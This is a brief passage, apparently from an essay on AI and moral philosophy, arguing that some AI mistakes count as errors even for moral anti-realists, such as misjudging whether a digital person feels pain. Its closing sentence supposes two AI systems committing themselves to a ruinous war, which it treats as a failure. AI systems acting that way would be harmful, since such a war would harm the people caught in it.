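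The other two examples depend less on this dispute. Many moral anti-realists still think there is a fact about whether a digital person can feel pain, so an AI could be wrong about it. And two AI systems that commit themselves to a ruinous war have failed by their own standards.
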